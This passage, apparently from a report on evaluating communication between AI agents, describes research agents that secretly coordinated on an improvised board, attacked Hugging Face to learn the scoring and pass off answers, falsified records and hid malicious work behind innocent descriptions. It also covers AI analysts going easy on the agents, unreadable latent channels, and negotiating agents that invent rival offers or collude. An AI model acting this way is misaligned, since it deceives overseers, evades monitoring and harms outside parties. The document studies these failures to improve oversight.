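The coordinator called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI removed part of the name). It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that led back to PHASEONE[big]. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. An agent at the end of a chain of assignments may never have exchanged a message with the coordinator, so an evaluator who read only that agent's trace could not tell where the work came from.

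Conventions also spread through the board. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent made one because the main list had become too long to read comfortably. A third agent's mailbox appeared eight hours after that, and within seven minutes a fourth agent had inspected it and made its own, which eventually collected 124 entries. Judging from the board alone, the later agents could all have copied earlier ones. The traces suggest that the second agent came up with the idea independently, and they include the fourth agent's reasoning for adopting the convention.

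The agents also invented a way to establish who had written a message. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The number of signed messages measures how widely agents adopted signing, but an evaluator needs the traces of the agents that read the messages to know whether signing gave those agents better reason to trust them.

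Investigators can't tell from the messages whether this coordination worked. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, but they ran no experiment to test this. They also acknowledge that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals.

### Why outsiders struggle to read the messages

The first message meant for other agents on the main board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The "zz" moves it to the top of the list, and HELP marks it as a request. PHASEONE comes from the name of the program in the agent's task, and ARV010841 identifies the fault in that program that the agent was supposed to use. NO_CONSUMER means that nothing else in the program uses the faulty part's output, and the agent had concluded from this that its task was impossible. SEEK_IDEA is a request for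 ideas.

An investigator can work out what a message means only with the task and the agent's reasoning at hand, and even then can easily get it wrong. Wijk and colleagues at first thought PHASEONE was a stage in one of the large projects, and learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. They also didn't know at first whether each name on the board always belonged to the same agent. In a few places, they quote a message and say they don't understand part of it.

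Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. The researchers suggest that the agents shared a lot of context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. If so, a judge model that rates messages for clarity could give a low score to one that its readers understood. An evaluator could also wrongly conclude that a message was understood, since an agent can respond confidently to a message it has misread. An evaluator could test for this by giving the message to a fresh copy of the model, asking what it means, and comparing the answer with the writer's reasoning. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the research model because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

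The researchers identified 5,855 such files in the full collection and decoded 4,489, but they ran or inspected only a small number. An evaluator who reports that an agent "shared a file" may know little about what the agent communicated.

### When AI agents analyse other AI agents

Three researchers could not read 1,300 very long traces in six days, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers spot-checked what they could, but often had to accept the agents' conclusions because both the evidence and the reports were hard to follow.

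The investigators caught several errors. While making an early chart, one analyst missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of traces. A scan for falsified records missed those of the agent that had founded the board. A scan for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, but only three to six were real. False positives like these are common in searches for rare events. Estimates also depended on the definition used. At least 20% of agents counted as interested in altering their records under a narrow definition, compared with about 50% under looser ones.

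The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent hid malicious work behind an innocent description, and the analyst that wrote up the episode never plainly called this deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the board had approved the agent's work. But the board consisted of other agents taking part in the same misconduct, so its approval was no excuse. Both analysts were the same model, which made the second review a weak check on the first.

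GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it. The researchers found no case in which it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They expect a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found.

The study doesn't report how often its AI analysts agreed with human readers overall, a rate that Cemri and colleagues did calculate for their judge. Its broad findings are still credible because they rest on many messages and several kinds of evidence, but the percentages for particular motives or behaviours deserve less confidence. A future investigation could check the analysts against human labels, as the shop would check its judge, and run the same scans with another developer's model.

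### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day, which Wijk and colleagues had not seen beforehand. The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could make those answers look legitimate. METR and Redwood repeated this finding in a statement to Forlini, reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

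The evidence favours Wijk and colleagues, but less clearly than their statement suggests. An AI analyst read the traces of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and could assign each one several motives. It marked 97 as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail.

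The accounts also conflict on falsified records. OpenAI reports that no falsification attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the traces OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those traces, but neither report shows that they do. An evaluator should find out which log a monitor reads before relying on that monitor.

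A smaller difference is when the board began. OpenAI's timeline puts the first entry at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00. Both are probably right, because the founding agent seems to have made test entries for about seven hours before it thought of using them to contact anyone. Whether those tests count as messages depends on whether an evaluator goes by the writer's intent or by what other agents could read.

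OpenAI's report also covers events before July, which Wijk and colleagues mostly could not investigate. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, beginning with a request for a missing file. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using shared storage as an improvised message board. They decided that the test could continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't recognise how significant the messages were.

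The number of messages between agents would have been a poor warning sign. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. The subject of the messages was more informative. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the benchmark's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A monitor that detected this pattern could have prompted someone to check what agents with apparently impossible tasks were discussing.

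Outsiders can check little of this. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' prompt and the examples of their messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. The report quotes the request for a missing file from May, but its longer example of a message is hypothetical. Wijk and colleagues print many real messages, but OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Other researchers can't relabel the messages and compare the results, as they could with a public dataset of traces.

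### Messages without words

The messages on the board were made of words, but developers have reasons to move further from ordinary language, because shorter messages cost less and take less time to produce. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) cites Optima, a system that trains agents to shorten their messages and avoid redundant ones. With enough context, an evaluator may still be able to decode a shortened message, but this becomes much harder when agents exchange the model's internal numbers instead of text.

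A language model normally produces one token at a time. Its last layer calculates a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the model turns this into a token, which becomes part of its next input. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS that leaves out the token. It works in four steps:

1. An agent reads the question and its instructions.
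2. The agent feeds its latest hidden state back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps. A fixed matrix *W* first converts the hidden state *h* into a suitable input, *e* = *hW*.
3. Software copies the agent's key-value cache, the numbers each layer has stored about everything the agent has processed, and places it ahead of the next agent's own.
4. The next agent continues from there. Only the last agent writes text, which is the answer to the question.

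Zou and colleagues tested this on nine benchmarks with open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Compared with single agents and groups that exchanged text, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate. It also produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast. But on one set of easy science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with LatentMAS (98.8%) than with text (99.1%). These are laboratory results, but other researchers are building on the method, including in *SkillMem* (2026).

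LatentMAS might appeal to the refund shop because it would give the payment agent the intake agent's whole working memory. That memory would include the receipt rule and the conversation in which nobody asked for a receipt, so the handoff could no longer omit that fact. But the payment agent might still ignore it, and the evaluator would have no written message to read.

Translating everything into text might not be practical either. Zou and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about how models represent meaning, a single step in one of their smaller models could carry as much information as about 236 tokens. This is an upper limit, and the receiving agent may use very little of that information.

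### What an evaluator can still measure

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, developed a way to find out how much the receiver uses. They intercept the message just before it reaches the receiver, replace it, and keep everything else the same. The receiver then answers the same question under four conditions:

- with the real message;
- with no message;
- with a message of similar length that the sender produced for a different question;
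- with a message that the receiver produced for itself, using the same amount of computing.

If removing a message changes the receiver's predictions, the receiver is sensitive to it. If the receiver does better with the real message than with one about another question, the content is useful. If it does better with the real message than with one it wrote itself, the sender has contributed something. This last comparison tests whether a group's success comes from extra computing.

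The total effect of a message on accuracy splits into two parts:

(real − none) = (other question − none) + (real − other question)

The table gives the results in percentage points for LatentMAS on two sets of maths problems.

| Model and benchmark | Total effect | Effect of a message about another question | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
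| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

In the first row, receiving any message hurt the smaller model, but the right content nearly made up for the harm, so the messages appear to do almost nothing. In the last row, the messages appear to help a great deal, but more than half of the gain remained when the message concerned a different problem. A developer who looked only at accuracy would misjudge both cases. The tests used only 100 problems for the first row and 60 for the second, so the reversal between the two models needs confirmation.

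Such experiments are still unusual. Zhang's review of 84 works related to training groups of agents found only one that explicitly estimated an individual message's contribution by considering what would have happened without it. The method also works with ordinary text. The shop could replace the handoff for order 4417 with one from another customer's refund and see whether the payment agent responds differently. If the agent still pays the original amount to the original card, it isn't relying on the handoff for those details.

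The replacement test measures whether a message matters, but doesn't show what it says. To look for particular content, an evaluator can train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a fact from the internal numbers. Zhang and Emu's audit includes a similar measure of whether the message reveals that the sender's own answer was correct. The shop could run several hundred test refunds, half of them with a receipt, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the messages contain information about the receipt. A staged test without the receipt would then show whether the payment agent acts on the difference.

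A probe finds only what it was trained to find, so it would not have revealed mailboxes or an unexpected coordinator. Researchers are also trying to turn internal states back into text, so that they can read them without choosing in advance what to look for. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes work that trains a second model to write out each hidden step, and a method that partly recovers intermediate calculations in maths problems. It also cites a probe that detected misaligned reasoning in a deliberately corrupted model whose answers looked acceptable. All of this work studies reasoning in single models, so it doesn't show that an evaluator could follow a conversation between several agents.

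Better records would help with any kind of message. Zhang has published a standard format for recording when agents start, delegate, communicate, use tools, return results, combine them and stop. If OpenAI had kept such a record of the improvised board in its test, the investigators would have had far less to reconstruct, although a standard log covers only the channels its designers know about. To replay an exchange of messages without words, a company would also have to store the numbers the agents sent and the exact version of the model. The shop could avoid much of this trouble if it let its agents pass internal states while they work out an answer but required a readable handoff, with the receipt field filled in, before any money moves. It would still need to test whether the payment agent acts on the readable handoff or on the hidden states that come with it.

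## Who can evaluate an exchange between agents with different owners?

The investigators of OpenAI's July incident could get their traces from a single company. But if the refund shop's purchasing agent buys kettles from a supplier's agent, each company has the messages and its own agent's trace, and normally nobody has the joint trace. Protocols such as A2A let the agents interact without revealing their reasoning or memory.

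Suppose the shop will pay at most $24 per kettle and the supplier will accept no less than $16. Neither knows the other's limit. The supplier's agent asks for $27 and adds that another buyer has offered $25. The shop's agent replies that it can't go above $24, and they settle on $23.

The reply is true, clear and relevant, so a judge model would probably rate it highly. But it helps the supplier, whose agent now knows it can hold out for a price near $24, at the expense of the shop, which might have paid as little as $16. An evaluator can't call the reply good or bad without deciding whose interests count.

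The shop can see that it paid $1 less than its limit, but it can't see that there was $8 to divide. It also can't tell whether the other buyer existed. The supplier's agent may have invented the offer or read an old note, and only the supplier's trace would show which. The supplier can't tell whether $24 was the shop's real limit or a bluff. Neither company can replay the negotiation with one message changed, because that would require both agents.

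### Measuring the deal and the negotiation

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by setting both sides' limits in advance. Its measure of results, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that an agent secures for its user. For a buyer, this is

outcome optimality = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

The shop's agent would score (24 − 23) / (24 − 16), or 0.125, and the supplier's agent 0.875. The two scores always add up to 1, so one side's score can rise only if the other's falls.

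The second measure, due diligence, is the share of decisions in which the agent did what a simple rule-based negotiator would have done. That negotiator gathers the relevant facts, opens with an offer that favours its user, and concedes only after trying better options. A high outcome score with low diligence suggests luck. The shop could estimate its agent's diligence from its own records, but it would need the supplier's limit to calculate the outcome score.

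Four models negotiated purchases and meeting times, always against Gemini 3 Flash. They nearly always reached an agreement, but in the purchases almost all the value went to the seller. GPT-4.1 scored low on both diligence and outcome in 95% of its purchases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated diligently but still got poor prices in about 90% of theirs. Telling GPT-5.4 to advocate for its user raised its outcome score by only 0.12.

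Gemini 3 Flash did badly as a buyer even when the seller was also Gemini 3 Flash, so weak negotiating ability may not be the whole explanation. The seller always made the first offer, which could have given it an advantage. The scheduling results are also hard to interpret, because Microsoft Research reports both that the average outcome was below the midpoint and that Gemini 3 Flash reached at least the midpoint, with good diligence, in 90% of tasks. Both can be true of that model only if many of its outcomes were close to the midpoint, or if the figures come from different versions of the test.

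Other evidence shows that reaching an agreement is a poor measure of success. A small model in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) booked a meeting in 92% of calendar games before any training on them. It got one of the user's favourite slots in 16% of games and a slot worth nothing to the user in 63%.

### Owners may not notice a bad deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real goods on behalf of different people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend in a market on Slack, where the agents negotiated without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

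Anthropic ran three more versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For items that sold in more than one version, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each over a fifth of the $12 median price. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and in another version Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

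The employees hardly noticed the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated them 4.05 and 4.06 on average. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The employees had seen the results of all four markets when they answered, which is more than a real customer would see.

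This was a small pilot among colleagues who had volunteered, and all the agents were versions of Claude. It still shows that customers can be satisfied despite a measurable loss. Anthropic found the loss because it could run the same market several times and compare prices. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that, before launching its own negotiating agents, Anthropic is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other party. An evaluator applying that standard would have to consider both sides.

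### When the owners want to cooperate

Divided records also cause problems when all the agents share a goal. In CalBench, five assistants each manage a private calendar with 16 slots, and no central authority can impose a schedule. Five three-person meetings arrive one at a time. The assistants discuss a meeting, and then each participant's assistant enters it in its own calendar. The meeting counts as scheduled only if all three choose the same slot and earlier meetings still match across calendars.

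Zou and colleagues measure how much an assistant discloses by how far the others' beliefs about its calendar move:

disclosure = Σ |*b* − 0.5|

The sum runs over the slots, and *b* is the probability that another assistant gives to a slot being occupied. Each probability starts at 0.5, so a message that raises it to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the sum. After each round, the researchers asked the models how their beliefs had changed, and counted only changes towards the truth. A separate judge model found more disclosure in the messages, so the researchers treat their figures as a lower bound.

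The table covers the 45 tasks in which some appointments were more disruptive to move than others. Avoidable disruption is measured on the assistant's own calendar. Uneven burden is how far that disruption is from the group's average.

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable disruption | Uneven burden | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
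| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |

Models that scheduled more meetings also tended to disclose more. This result comes from only seven models playing in mixed groups, so it doesn't establish that disclosure caused the success, but conventional scheduling programs showed a similar pattern on the same tasks. A program that sent the organiser the cost of every slot scheduled all the meetings, while the most private program disclosed nothing and scheduled 49%.

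Zou and colleagues stress a conflict between privacy and fairness. GPT-5.4 Mini disclosed little, and it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of its audited messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models. Other assistants therefore had less reason to spare its appointments, and its users suffered more avoidable disruption than any other model's users. Llama 4 Maverick disclosed even less, yet its burden was spread most evenly, so the conflict depends on which facts an assistant withholds.

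A user of GPT-5.4 Mini could see that an appointment had moved, but not that a less disruptive schedule existed, because that depends on the other four calendars. CalBench also assumes that assistants report truthfully, so it doesn't cover an assistant that exaggerates how disruptive a change would be in order to make others move. That exaggeration would be hard to detect from one calendar.

### Grounds for trusting another owner's agent

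The shop can't inspect the supplier's agent, so it needs some other reason to rely on what that agent writes. Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework for the Australian AI Safety Institute describes three possible grounds for trust. It lists controls but doesn't test them.

**Direct knowledge** is available when one organisation runs all the agents. It can fail when an agent that lacks permission for an action asks one that has permission to perform it, and the second agent assumes the request is authorised. An organisation can also wrongly believe it knows every agent involved. For example, a service built for human customers may already be dealing with customers' agents.

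In a marketplace whose operator sets rules for everyone, trust usually rests on a third party's word. The operator can vouch for a company without knowing what its agent will do. Even when it has vouched for both companies, their agents may use the word "deadline" differently, or one may act on permission that its owner has withdrawn. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that checks its $20,000 limit only when a negotiation begins. Its owner cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through, and the agent closes the deal under the old limit.

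**Past behaviour** may be the only basis for judging an agent on the open internet, and it is the easiest to manipulate. An agent can behave well until the stakes make cheating worthwhile. If a supplier's agent honours 50 orders of $100 and then cheats on one of $10,000, it has been honest in 98% of its deals, but those deals account for only a third of the money. An agent can also register several identities that praise one another (a Sybil attack). On Moltbook, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Even if one person runs many agents honestly, a reputation system that counts each agent as an independent source would be misleading.

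### Controls and shared records

Some of the controls are available to each company alone, but others need an agreement or a common platform.

| Who applies it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Each owner | Have a person approve large commitments; keep information about different trading partners apart; test against simulated partners |
| The owners together, by agreement | Define key terms; require joint tests and incident reports; settle in advance how to resolve disputes |
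| The platform | Enforce message formats; make both agents confirm the terms; allow a cooling-off period; watch for patterns such as matching price rises |

Owners can't always be left to apply controls themselves, because they may profit from collusion, as when sellers' agents keep prices high together and customers pay more. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the shared agreement require monitoring. On the open internet, where no such agreement exists, a company can do little more than treat every unknown agent as untrusted and limit what its own agent can commit to.

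To reconstruct a disputed deal, the companies would need identities that link each agent to its owner, a shared log in which any alteration can be detected, and each company's signature on the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the company to its record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) presents a prototype for checking such evidence without access to either company's systems. The prototype packages each message with proof of who signed it, that it was logged, and that the sender had authority to act. It counts a message as delivered only if the recipient signed a receipt. In tests on 300 invented healthcare cases, it accepted valid packages and rejected all 17 defective ones. The tests show that the checks can work, but they didn't involve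 separate organisations, so they don't show whether companies would agree to them.

In the kettle example, such a package could prove that the supplier's agent wrote that another buyer had offered $25, but not that the buyer existed. A log can also leave things out. The one described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) exposes later changes to recorded events but doesn't guarantee that every event gets recorded. Even the ability to detect changes is rare, since *Auditable Agents* (2026) found it in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

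Joint tests could fill some of the gaps. The shop and the supplier could test their agents in a shared sandbox with invented price limits, which would let them calculate outcome scores without revealing their real limits. But a test covers only the companies that take part, and 42 of the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined fixed the group's membership in advance. The shop would have to repeat the test for each new supplier, or simulate the supplier's agent and accept that the real one may behave differently.

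### Owner, platform or auditor

| Evaluator | What it can see | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner | The messages, its own agent's trace and its own limits | To find faults that cost it money, but not those that benefit it |
| The platform | Messages and prices across many deals, and traces if the owners supply them | To keep users' confidence, but also to keep deals and fees coming |
| An independent auditor | Whatever the owners or the law let it see, possibly both traces | To protect its reputation, but also to keep the client that pays it |

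Each owner is well placed to judge whether its own agent was careful. The shop has a strong reason to check whether its agent gave away its price limit, and it can do so from its own records. The supplier has much less reason to investigate whether its agent invents rival buyers.

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. A seller pays for verification, but part of the benefit goes to buyers, who can spend less on their own checks, so sellers may provide too little of it. They may also provide too much when it helps them extract more from buyers, for example by proving that a buyer can afford a high price. An evaluator should therefore ask what a seller has verified, because proof that an agent followed its pricing rule doesn't show that the price was reasonable.

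A platform can detect patterns that no single owner would see, such as a supplier's agent that mentions a rival buyer in every negotiation. But a platform that earns a fee on each sale may be satisfied with a high rate of completed deals, the measure that proved misleading in Microsoft Research's tests. Collecting everyone's traces would also make the platform an attractive target. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a set of privacy tests, found that when agents communicate through a coordinator, the risk of leaks is concentrated in the coordinator.

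An auditor with both agents' traces could settle the most questions, including whether the rival buyer existed. The auditor's independence depends on its terms of access. In the OpenAI investigation, for example, the company limited what the researchers could examine and publish. In trade between companies, an auditor would be harder for either side to influence if a contract gave it the same access to both and required them to split the auditor's fee.

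### Sharing records without giving away secrets

Shared records are most useful after something has gone wrong. Without them, the shop and the supplier can each produce a trace in which their own agent acted reasonably, and a customer who receives a faulty kettle may not learn who was responsible. Shared records would also let the companies find a recurring misunderstanding that each would otherwise see as an isolated error.

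The case against sharing records is that the most useful ones are often the most sensitive. The shop's trace contains its price limit, which the supplier could use in every later negotiation. It may also contain customers' details that the shop has no right to pass on. Once the supplier has a copy, the shop can't take it back. Masking names wouldn't solve this, because the supplier could infer the price limit from the reasoning around it.

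Companies could instead keep full traces sealed and open only what a dispute requires. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each event by default and lets the owner reveal events one at a time. But an owner who chooses which events to reveal can leave out the damaging ones, so the contract should let the auditor choose. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes running the audit in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that shields data even from the machine's operator. The auditor could examine private records there and release only its findings.

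Even an auditor's finding can reveal the other side's secret limit. Suppose an auditor tells the shop only that its agent's outcome score was 0.125. The shop knows that it paid $1 less than its own limit, so it can divide $1 by 0.125, find that there was $8 to share, and work out that the supplier would have accepted $16. If the auditor said only that the score was below 0.5, the shop could still work out that the supplier's limit was under $22. An average over many suppliers would protect each one's limit much better, but the shop couldn't use it to decide which supplier to avoid.
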